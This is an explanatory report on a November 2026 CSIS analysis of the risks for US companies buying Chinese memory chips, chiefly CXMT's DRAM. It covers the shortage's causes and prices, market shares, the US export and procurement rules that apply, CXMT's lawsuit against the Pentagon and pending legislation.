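# The CSIS report of November 2026 on the risks of US companies buying Chinese memory chips

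## The memory shortage and the Chinese suppliers

Lauryn Williams's report *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* covers the risks of Chinese memory chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it on November 19, 2026. The report concerns US companies that cannot get enough conventional DRAM, the working memory of laptops, phones, cars and ordinary servers. These companies must either buy it from Chinese makers, despite the national-security risks, or accept a shortage.

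DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM made by stacking and connecting several chips, so that data reaches an AI processor faster and with less energy. Other DRAM is called conventional, and is mainly DDR4 and the newer DDR5, used in PCs and servers, and low-power LPDDR, used in phones.

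### Why conventional DRAM ran short

HBM is made of DRAM, so a silicon wafer that a factory uses for HBM can't be used for conventional DRAM such as laptop memory. The three established makers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, acknowledge that they prioritize HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a July 2026 explainer by Williams. SK Hynix, the main memory supplier to the AI-chip designer Nvidia, has prioritized it most. By 2027 a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM, as much memory as two dozen 16-gigabyte laptops. By some estimates, data centres will consume between 50 and 70 percent of all memory chips made in 2026.

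By the autumn this was only part of the cause, because AI data centres had begun to buy conventional DRAM in bulk as well, and laptop makers now had to bid against companies such as Amazon and Microsoft for much the same product. According to figures from the market-research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026), HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. HBM's share of all DRAM revenue still fell, because revenue from DDR chips rose by 500 percent and from LPDDR by almost 400. Counterpoint attributes this to agentic AI, software that carries out long tasks on its own and relies more on general-purpose processors (CPUs) than a chatbot does. Cloud firms used to install four AI processors for every CPU and now install two. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's newest rack also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as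 much as in the previous generation. TrendForce, a rival research firm, reached a similar conclusion from companies' orders. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply agreements and then ordered still more server memory, and that those extra orders did most to push up contract prices in the third quarter.

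Even buyers willing to pay more cannot always get the memory they need, because makers have been restricting shipments. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. The sources were probably describing the supply left for customers without long-term agreements rather than total output, since TrendForce expects the industry to ship more bits in the fourth quarter. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028.

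### What DRAM costs

Large customers buy most of their memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with the makers at regular intervals. Smaller lots trade on a spot market for immediate delivery. The clearest contract series tracks the price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, which rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's November 2026 article *Memory price skyrockets*. Each chip holds two gigabytes, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight. At those prices, the eight chips went from about $70 to $384.

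Prices for the older DDR4 generation have risen too. The benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, or $3.44 per gigabit, compared with $3.00 for the newer DDR5 chip a month earlier. One likely reason is that the three established makers are moving to more advanced processes and leaving older products to small Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond. The price of general-purpose PC memory set another record in November, its eighth monthly rise in a row, though weak demand for PCs slowed the increase, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), a Korean business report of December 1. A day later, Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) cited a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, according to which DRAM prices had been at a record for ten months in a row.

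Other estimates of the rise in DRAM costs vary. Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) reports a tripling, while Akhter's *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026) reports a quadrupling over a shorter time. The two figures start from different dates and measure different things.

| What the figure follows | Period | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | October 2025 to September 2026 | 5.5 times | TechRadar |
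| "Certain memory chips, known as DRAM" | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | About 4 times | Akhter |
| DRAM costs, product not named | 18 months to August 2026 | 3 times | Semafor |
| DRAM price in Nikkei's count | End of 2025 to the latest month | More than 2 times | Edaily |
| DRAM in general, per gigabit | An undated earlier level (20 to 30 cents) to October 2026 (about $2) | About 7 to 10 times | TechRadar |

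The quadrupling by August is roughly consistent with the DDR5 series, given that the series kept rising into September. Nikkei's smaller multiple starts later, after the first jump in autumn 2025. Semafor's tripling is harder to reconcile with the others. It covers the longest of the dated periods but shows a smaller rise than Akhter's, so the two cannot track the same price unless DRAM became cheaper between early and autumn 2025. Semafor's figure may be an average over many products and contracts. The first row is the most relevant for a company buying DDR5 today.

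Price increases are now slowing. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, then by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second and at most 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then be 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. On the spot market, sellers were already cutting prices in mid-November to clear stock, most of all for DDR4, while buyers waited for further cuts, according to 서's *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (2026). Spot prices sometimes turn before contract prices do, but a few weeks of falling prices in the smaller spot market are weak evidence that the shortage is ending, and TrendForce still expects DRAM supply to stay tight throughout 2027.

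### Who pays and who profits

According to CSIS, DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of a smartphone or laptop, and device makers have passed on much of the price increase. Dell went into 2026 expecting to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent. The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned in April of "an increasing impact on our business". By June he was defending higher prices on new products, saying the situation had become "unsustainable". Some PC makers have resorted to putting recycled, outdated components into new machines.

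The shortage also hurts companies outside consumer electronics. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, reported higher costs for its mobile base stations. Carmakers are more vulnerable than their modest memory needs suggest, because they cannot switch suppliers quickly. They must qualify every new part, which takes months of testing before they can use a new supplier's chip. *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues that European car plants and factories have little use for advanced AI chips but need large amounts of ordinary memory.

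Price increases did not seem to deter consumers at first. In the July explainer, Best Buy reported that shoppers were still buying laptops regardless of price. By the third quarter, phone and PC shipments had fallen by about 20 percent. Some of that drop may have occurred because manufacturers lacked the chips to build more devices, but weak demand clearly contributed. TrendForce judges that PC and phone makers are near the limit of the memory costs they can absorb, and some Chinese buyers have begun to postpone purchases because DRAM is too expensive.

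Memory makers are having their best years on record. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier, although bits shipped rose by only about 4 percent in the quarter. Samsung, which makes memory and also uses it in its phones, posted a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (roughly $80 billion) that quarter, even though its phone division made a loss.

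Large cloud firms are among the winners, though less clearly than CSIS suggested in July, when it said higher prices were not a binding constraint on them. Memory makers give them priority, and price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volumes bought. But TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND flash would take up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grew by half. Those estimates imply that spending on everything else (buildings, processors, power equipment) would fall by about a tenth in 2027. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for the 2027 memory market, so the fall may be smaller. Even so, a cloud company can commit to several years of supply and bear the cost, which a small electronics firm or a university cannot.

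### The makers and their shares

The July explainer put the combined share of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron at 95 percent of global memory supply. Newer figures for DRAM show a lower combined share for the three and a notable one for a Chinese firm, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Counterpoint gave CXMT 10 percent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 percent a year earlier (권 2026, *中 CXMT, D램 점유율 10%로 ‘껑충’…삼성·SK 빈틈 파고들었다*). In Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter, the latest available, CXMT slipped to 9 percent, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 and Micron 21, for a total of 88 percent (박 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

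Two independent checks support the lower number. In TrendForce's own ranking for the same quarter, the three established makers have 87.1 percent. CXMT reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion), about 9 percent of the $192.6 billion that TrendForce counts for the whole industry.

The explainer gives no date or measure for its 95 percent figure, so the gap can't be explained with certainty. The most likely explanation is that the figure is old. MERICS put CXMT's market share at 5 percent in 2025, which leaves 95 percent if one ignores the small Taiwanese makers. CXMT then doubled its share within a year, faster than commonly used figures are updated. For a US buyer, the older figure is still roughly right in practice, since the same explainer lists only the three established makers as suppliers to the US market.

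A share of revenue also differs from a share of chips, because HBM sells at a high price. CXMT is still developing its version of HBM3, a generation behind the HBM4 that its rivals now ship. Its sales are therefore almost all conventional DRAM, and its share of that market must be higher than 9 percent. Counterpoint expects CXMT's overall revenue share to slip further as Samsung and SK Hynix deliver more HBM4, even if CXMT's output does not fall.

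CXMT, based in Hefei, is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. It grew by supplying Chinese phone and server companies, with some state help, while the established makers were turning to HBM. Huawei is a customer, and Xiaomi's recent folding phone, the 18 Fold, contains CXMT's DRAM. In July 2026 CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan by listing on Shanghai's exchange for technology shares. Its first half-year report after the listing showed a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). In the third quarter its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was close to 90 percent. Margins that high mean CXMT is also charging shortage prices, so a US company might get chips from it that it could not get elsewhere, but probably not at low prices.

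Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest maker of NAND flash. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that YMTC shipped 16 percent of the world's NAND bits in the third quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, but ranked fifth by revenue, with 13 percent, because it sells little of the expensive storage used in servers. The Pentagon lists both CXMT and YMTC as Chinese military companies.

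YMTC matters less to the present shortage because its NAND flash cannot replace DRAM, and the NAND market is already loosening. The price of the general-purpose NAND used in memory cards and USB sticks fell in November for the first time in 23 months, and TrendForce expects oversupply and falling contract prices from the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Device makers short of DRAM have looked to CXMT instead. Apple and Dell were evaluating its chips in August 2026, according to Akhter, and Acer, Asus and HP had already put limited numbers of Chinese chips into notebooks, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Semafor. They kept the orders small partly because they feared annoying SK Hynix and Samsung, which still supply most of their memory.

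## What the CSIS report says

In the summary of her November report, Williams writes that US companies looking for conventional DRAM must "weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations". This account is based on that two-sentence summary, not the full text. The summary treats the choice as one for companies to make. It doesn't say whether they should buy Chinese memory, and it makes no recommendations to the government.

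Williams is deputy director of CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program and a senior fellow. She also works on subjects other than chips, such as AI's effect on intelligence work, which she and Matt Pearl discussed with a retired brigadier general in the CSIS podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*. Her November report is a policy analysis, not a laboratory test of CXMT's chips or an audit of the company.

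Others at CSIS have also worked on the shortage. In a September analysis, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) raises the possibility that today's investment will lead to overcapacity. CSIS also organized a discussion, *Understanding the Memory Chip Crunch & the Way Ahead*, on the shortage's causes, its effects on the technology sector and possible remedies.

### Williams's paper of July 2026

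Williams discussed the policy options in the CSIS explainer of July 2026, which she wrote as five questions and answers. She mostly reports what companies, lawmakers and experts want, without choosing between them. Her views may have changed by November.

She thinks the memory shortage could weaken the US in its competition with China over AI, because AI depends on computing power, which depends on memory. But she expects the domestic economy to suffer the largest immediate harm, with smaller companies, universities and even governments getting less computing power. Through 2027, expensive memory could also slow the spread of PCs built to run AI, and she expects the cheapest computers to be badly affected.

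Williams is also uneasy about the suppliers the US already has. According to CSIS, even Micron makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States. Williams considers Samsung and SK Hynix trusted suppliers but sees heavy reliance on supply from across the Pacific as a weakness in itself. Refusing Chinese chips would therefore not be enough to make the American supply secure.

### What industry asked the government to do

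Nine industry associations, representing many kinds of electronics makers, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about an "urgent imbalance in the market for memory chips". They warned of dearer electronics and internet equipment and of disruption to the manufacture of cars and medical devices. As Williams summarizes it in the CSIS explainer, industry asked the government to:

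1. increase memory production in the United States and allied countries;
2. pursue trade deals that make supply chains more resilient;
3. make sure that existing output reaches companies that sell to consumers;
4. re-examine funding under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, for ways to relieve the shortage;
5. deal with regulatory barriers that limit global supply.

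None of these requests mentions Chinese memory. The request for more production covers only the United States and its allies. The request about regulatory barriers could refer to the restrictions on Chinese makers, but it could equally refer to permits for new factories. Apple has argued for Chinese chips more openly than anyone else, and lawmakers have hinted that other, unnamed US technology companies are exploring the idea.

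Most of the listed options would do little for a company that needs chips now. Micron's two new factories in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, and CSIS does not expect SK Hynix's new plants to ease the shortage before late that year. Intel's chief executive expected no relief until 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive expected demand to exceed supply by 2030 even with new factories. Converting existing plants might be faster. Williams says the memory makers could form partnerships with other chipmakers whose factories are suitable, but she names no candidates and gives no timetable.

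More subsidy would probably not speed things up much either. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives of all kinds. Micron alone took in about that much from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, based on its share of the industry's revenue. A lack of money no longer holds these companies back, and a factory takes years to build regardless of who pays for it.

Of the requests, only redirecting existing output could help device makers within months. It would not increase the supply of memory, so any chips laptop makers gained would come from other buyers. Some of the conventional DRAM that cloud companies now buy could go to device makers without any change in production, but the government would be taking it from customers with multi-year agreements.

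It is also unclear how Washington would get memory makers to prioritize American buyers. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, worried mainly about carmakers, has asked Lutnick to put American demand first in dealings with all three established makers. Subsidies give the government some leverage over Micron, to which it awarded more than $6 billion for factories in Idaho and New York, but very little over SK Hynix. According to CSIS, SK Hynix stands to receive a little over $450 million, less than 1 percent of its DRAM revenue in a single quarter at recent prices. Washington can pressure foreign companies in other ways, such as tariffs, but those could raise memory prices further.

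### The chipmakers' objections

The three established makers want the government to stay out of the memory market. *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026) reported their position on July 3. According to CSIS, they argue that government action on prices or production capacity could "distort" the market and worsen the shortage, and they also oppose letting Chinese makers in.

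The warning about distortion has some merit. A price cap would encourage buyers to order more while giving makers less reason to expand. Samsung and SK Hynix are planning to spend more than $500 billion on new South Korean factories. If Howell's concern about overcapacity proves right, government pressure to build even more now could leave the industry with too many when demand weakens.

The same argument is less clearly a reason to avoid Chinese chips. A laptop maker doesn't distort the market by buying from CXMT when Samsung has nothing to sell, but a government would be intervening in the market if it blocked the purchase. The chipmakers could fairly answer that CXMT has had state help and so doesn't compete on equal terms. However, that is still an argument for one kind of intervention, and the chipmakers are earning record profits from the shortage and would lose sales to a new competitor.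 The security case against buying from CXMT doesn't depend on these arguments about the market.

### Chinese memory only in products sold in China

In July, Williams describes a compromise, China-only use, in which American companies would put Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. Everyone else would benefit indirectly. If Apple used CXMT's chips in phones for Chinese customers, it could put the Samsung or Micron chips it would have used there into phones for other countries. Williams says the restriction might reduce the risks to US supply chains and cybersecurity, but she doesn't endorse it. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* concludes that the US should welcome Chinese memory on those terms.

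The restriction suits some companies, such as Apple, which sells many phones in China, much better than others. An American medical device manufacturer that sells almost nothing there could not use the option, and would gain only if Apple's purchases left more memory for other buyers. Even then, a cloud company might buy that memory first.

The restriction doesn't deal with every objection to buying. It would keep Chinese memory out of most devices used by Americans, which matters if the worry is spying or sabotage. But American money would still go to CXMT, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, and a phone maker could still come to depend on CXMT for its Chinese models. Opponents in Congress want stricter policy. In a letter described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick Hold Firm on Chinese Memory Chips Ban*, two representatives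 urged Lutnick to tighten export controls on Chinese memory makers and oppose efforts to help them sell abroad.

Companies have their own reason to hesitate, because a later change in US policy could waste the work they put into qualification. Apple has asked the government for assurances that CXMT will not face future sanctions, according to Akhter. This is one case of a short-term need conflicting with a longer-term consideration, though Williams does not specify in her summary which considerations she means.

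### The call for a cost-benefit analysis

Williams did not say in July whether the government should allow China-only use. She wrote that unnamed experts first wanted substantial further cost-benefit analysis, covering the economic and security trade-offs and the effect on technological competition between the US and China.

The CSIS explainer left several questions open, so a decision to ban or to allow the purchases would have rested partly on guesses. Williams did not estimate how many chips CXMT could spare for American buyers or what it would charge them, so the size of the benefit was unknown. Among the risks, she mentioned cybersecurity without explaining how anyone might use a memory chip to attack a device, and she did not discuss how companies or officials would keep products made for China from being resold elsewhere. The title of the November report refers to evaluating the risks,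 which suggests that she went on to address at least those.

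## What US law allows companies to buy

A private US company may legally buy CXMT's chips today and put them in consumer products. None of the four federal measures that affect Chinese memory makers forbids this. The Entity List and EAR 744.23 are export rules, so they govern what companies sell to a Chinese chipmaker. The 1260H list and Section 5949 cover what the government buys and what its contractors supply to it.

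| Measure | Who has to comply | What it restricts | CXMT's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list, enforced through Section 805 | The Pentagon | Its purchases from listed companies | On the list, and suing to get off it |
| Entity List | Exporters of US goods and technology | Unlicensed sales to listed companies | Apparently not on the list |
| EAR 744.23 | Exporters of US goods and technology | Unlicensed supplies to advanced chip plants in China | Depends on the plant; the newest lines probably count |
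| Section 5949 | Federal agencies and their contractors | Federal purchases of electronics containing certain Chinese chips, from December 23, 2027 | Named in the law |

### The 1260H list

Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to keep a list of Chinese military companies. Under the definition quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company qualifies if the Chinese army, or another body under the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, owns it, controls it or uses it as an agent. A company without such ties also qualifies if it is "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. In both cases the company must also do commercial business, such as manufacturing or exporting.

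The list doesn't by itself prohibit any trade, but Congress has since attached consequences to being listed, notably in Section 805 of the defence act for fiscal 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says that since June 30, 2026 it has been barred from buying from listed companies or firms they control. From June 30, 2027, the ban also covers listed companies' goods and services that reach the Pentagon through another seller.

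The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) pointed out that Section 805 exempts components, which federal law defines as items the government receives as part of a finished product or of another component. A CXMT chip inside a laptop seems to fit that definition, so Section 805 would still let the Pentagon buy the laptop. A CXMT memory module bought as a spare probably wouldn't count as a component. Section 805 also binds only the Pentagon, not the rest of the federal government, according to a legal note on JD Supra.

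### Export rules: the Entity List and EAR 744.23

Sending US goods, software or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence. YMTC has been on the list since December 2022. CXMT still appears not to be on it, given Apple's request for assurances against future sanctions.

Both statuses govern exports to the supplier, so neither decides whether a US company may buy its chips. A listing could still hurt the buyer, because the supplier would find it harder to get American tools and spare parts, and the buyer would need a licence before sending the supplier any controlled software or engineering data.

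EAR 744.23, a section of the Export Administration Regulations, applies even to Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, publishes the text as *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. For chip factories, it works as follows:

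- If an exporter knows that an item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips, it needs a licence. This covers any item under US export rules, however ordinary.
- If the exporter knows that the plant makes chips but not how advanced they are, it needs a licence only for certain electronics-related items, mainly production equipment, materials, software and technology.
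- For companies with headquarters in China, BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence. For companies from the United States and a group of friendly countries, it presumes approval, unless a Chinese parent owns most of the company.
- Assembly, testing and packaging don't count as production, provided they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

A CXMT factory counts as advanced if its DRAM exceeds certain technical limits. The company's DDR5 lines probably exceed them, but a line for older chips might not. In December 2024, BIS (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and some high-bandwidth memory. Like the earlier controls, these limit what China can obtain and don't restrict what Americans can buy from it.

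EAR 744.23 could still apply to a US buyer during qualification, because it covers technology as well as machines. Buying a standard CXMT chip and testing it in an American laboratory exports nothing. But sending CXMT unpublished engineering data so that it can adapt the chip might require a licence that BIS would be inclined to refuse. US companies are therefore safest buying CXMT's standard parts unmodified.

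### Section 5949

Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 comes closest to a ban on Chinese memory. From December 23, 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, a large Chinese maker of processors and other logic chips. The ban also covers the three companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. It has no exception for components, so agencies may not buy a laptop that contains even one CXMT chip.

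For critical systems, such as those for intelligence work or weapons, agencies also may not buy a product that uses another product containing a banned chip. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station controlling a drone that contains such a chip.

The council published a proposed rule to carry out Section 5949 on February 17, 2026 and took comments until April 20, so details may change in the final version, including its coverage of commercial products such as laptops. Section 5949 does not mention commercial products, so under federal purchasing law it would not apply to them unless officials formally determined that it should. Off-the-shelf goods need a separate determination. Officials intend to make both, and to include even the smallest purchases, which agencies make with little paperwork. Without those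 determinations, the ban would miss most of the computers that agencies buy.

The proposal has several exceptions. Agencies can keep equipment they own on the starting date and use the banned chips to repair it for the rest of its life. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt for one more year, until December 23, 2028. The ban covers information technology and telecoms services but exempts most other commercial services, so a hotel that takes government guests doesn't need to investigate the memory in its computers.

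Agency heads can also waive the ban for renewable periods of up to two years. They must find that no compliant product is available when needed, either at US market prices or at a price that isn't prohibitive, and that the waiver is unlikely to compromise critical national security interests. Agencies would not easily meet the price condition for laptops because the memory shortage has raised market prices for everyone. An agency that pays 20 percent more for a computer with Samsung memory is still paying the market price. An agency could more easily justify a waiver for a specialized instrument with only one manufacturer. Several cabinet secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence could grant waivers on national security grounds without meeting the price condition.

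#### What contractors must do

Companies bidding for federal contracts would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in their products and certify the result. They would not need an outside audit and could rely in good faith on their suppliers' certificates. A contractor that later discovered a banned chip in something it had delivered would have 72 hours to report it, whereas Section 5949 would have allowed up to 60 days. Contractors that report on time are protected from civil liability, but if they made the product themselves they must also show a serious effort to find and remove the chips.

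The FAR Council estimates the cost to business and government at $530 million in the first year and about $1.9 billion over ten years. It expects 45,900 prime contractors to certify each year and 5 percent of them (2,295) to disclose banned chips in a bid. That share could be higher if more computer makers adopt CXMT's memory to get through the shortage.

Section 5949 mainly regulates what contractors sell to the government. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no blanket ban on contractors' own use of the chips. An engineering firm with federal contracts could therefore keep CXMT memory in its office computers, unless those computers were part of what it supplied.

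The proposal would also require contractors to tell other customers about banned chips if they design chips using US technology and buy from SMIC, or from a company that the government adds to the ban later. Buying from CXMT or YMTC wouldn't trigger this duty. The FAR Council writes that disclosure will make the entire US semiconductor market more transparent, which seems optimistic because a laptop maker could use CXMT's DRAM without having to tell consumers.

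### One laptop maker and three customers

Suppose a US company puts CXMT's DRAM in three laptops, one for consumers in Europe, one for consumers in the United States and one for a federal agency. This example leaves out tariffs and European law.

None of the four measures stops the company from selling the European model. The company sends nothing to CXMT when it sells the model, and no US agency is buying. The 1260H list could embarrass the company but would not restrict it. The company could face a legal problem only if it gave CXMT controlled technology while qualifying the chip before production.

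The same is true of the American consumer model, as long as only consumers buy it. But federal agencies also buy off-the-shelf computers, sometimes in small numbers from a reseller. From December 23, 2027, the reseller would have to certify that those computers contained no CXMT chips, and would ask the manufacturer. Manufacturers often use memory from several suppliers in the same model, so the manufacturer would have to know which units contained CXMT chips. It would be simpler to sell agencies a separate model, with its own model number and memory from other suppliers.

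For the federal model, the date of purchase matters most. Section 5949 would not prevent a civilian agency from buying the laptop in November 2027 and keeping it afterwards, but by January 2028 the agency would need an exception or a waiver to buy it. The company could hardly claim that the agency had no alternative source, since other laptops with Korean or American memory would be on sale. If the customer were the Pentagon, Section 805 would also apply. Its exception for components would probably cover the chip, but Section 5949 would still rule out the laptop from late December 2027.

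The restriction on federal purchases starts in just over a year, so a company that spends months qualifying CXMT's memory now would have little time to sell products containing it to federal agencies. It could still sell them to consumers.

### CXMT's disputed listing

The Pentagon put CXMT on the 1260H list in January 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Pentagon posted a new list to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on February 13, 2026. The new list added several well-known Chinese companies and dropped CXMT and YMTC, but the Pentagon withdrew it within hours and gave no public explanation. That morning, the FAR Council had filed its proposal for Section 5949, which names both companies as banned suppliers.

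The next update, in June, included both again. TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026), citing Chinese media, counted 80 parent companies and 188 Chinese entities on the new list. CXMT says the Pentagon "relisted" it, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), says the Trump administration kept it on the list. Reuters' wording fits better with a removal that lasted less than a day.

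The Commerce Department has meanwhile reportedly decided to hold off adding CXMT to the Entity List. The two decisions are legally consistent because the departments apply different tests, but a US company can learn little from them about future policy. Commerce still lets Americans sell CXMT anything that doesn't need a licence for another reason, even though the other department treats the company as part of China's defence industry.

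CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28 in the federal district court in Washington, asking to be removed from the list. The company says it makes and sells DRAM for civilian and commercial use and is "not affiliated with the Chinese military". It argues that the decision was arbitrary and unsupported by the evidence, and that the Pentagon violated its right to due process. CXMT had sent the Pentagon information for more than a year, and says the Pentagon never adequately explained why it reversed its February decision.

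The Pentagon's reasons for listing CXMT have also changed. Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* reports that the Pentagon originally based the listing on an argument about "military grade" chips, which the article describes as remarkably weak. CXMT answers that its products follow the ordinary industry standard for memory. In June the Pentagon instead cited CXMT's ties to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and to the body that holds the state's shares in companies.

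The newer argument may be harder for CXMT to defeat. Evidence that the army neither owns the company nor buys from it would count against a claim of military control, but a company can be a military-civil fusion contributor without army ownership or purchases. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) quotes Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, who expects the case to test whether broad ties to the ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough. Recent cases involving the laser-sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotech company WuXi AppTec suggest to Shi that judges will examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. Alibaba sued in June and in July won a temporary reprieve from a restriction on lobbying. Temporary relief is much less than removal from the list, though, and the article comes from the *South China Morning Post*,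 which Alibaba owns.

CXMT's case still appears to be pending. A victory would free the company from Section 805 and make it a less awkward supplier for American brands. But it would not open the federal market to laptops with CXMT memory, because Section 5949 names CXMT and applies regardless of the Pentagon's list.

### What Congress may change

Congress is finishing the defence act for fiscal 2027, which could include new chip controls. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of export bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) names three bills and reports that Scott's approval was the last they needed to go into the defence package. The final text was not yet public on December 4.

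Two of the bills concern AI processors. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips after export. The MATCH Act matters more for memory. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiations softened the bill, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not ban it from doing so.

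None of these bills would make it illegal to buy a CXMT chip. But if the MATCH Act covers machines that CXMT uses, it could leave the company with fewer chips to sell or make its production less reliable.

The House version of the defence act, which passed on July 22, would bar the Pentagon from buying some Chinese chips made of silicon carbide, a material for power electronics, rather than memory chips, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In July, a group of lawmakers also urged Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and to press allies to do the same (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). An import ban would affect consumer laptops sold in the US, which none of the four existing measures cover.

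## The case for buying Chinese memory

Companies that want to buy Chinese memory argue mainly that memory is scarce. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, whether Washington should ease its restrictions. Cook replied that "everything needs to be on the table" and "I think we should look at all supply," according to Reuters' *Apple to raise prices due to memory chip shortage* (2026). He also offered Apple's money to help expand capacity, though Apple had no plans to build its own memory factories. Six weeks later Apple said that severe supply constraints would affect iPhone and Mac sales in the coming months, according to Oreskovic's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026). If a company as rich as Apple can't get enough memory, smaller ones are unlikely to do better. Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide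 told The Wire China that export controls worry every Western company, but that many customers will now take "anything they can get".

### Apple's request to the administration

Apple approached the Commerce Department in the spring of 2026 for a guarantee that it would not add CXMT to the Entity List, according to The Next Web's *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report based on six people familiar with the talks. The article says a listing would force American buyers to get a licence, but the Entity List restricts only exports. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Apple can still buy off-the-shelf memory from YMTC, which is already on the list.

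Apple's experience in 2022 probably explains why it wanted the guarantee anyway. It was then considering YMTC's NAND flash for iPhones and promised to use the chips only in phones sold in China, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple may struggle to get clearance for Chinese RAM*. Marco Rubio and three other senators objected to any partnership with YMTC, "no matter the intended market". Less than three months later, the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List. Apple dropped the plan.

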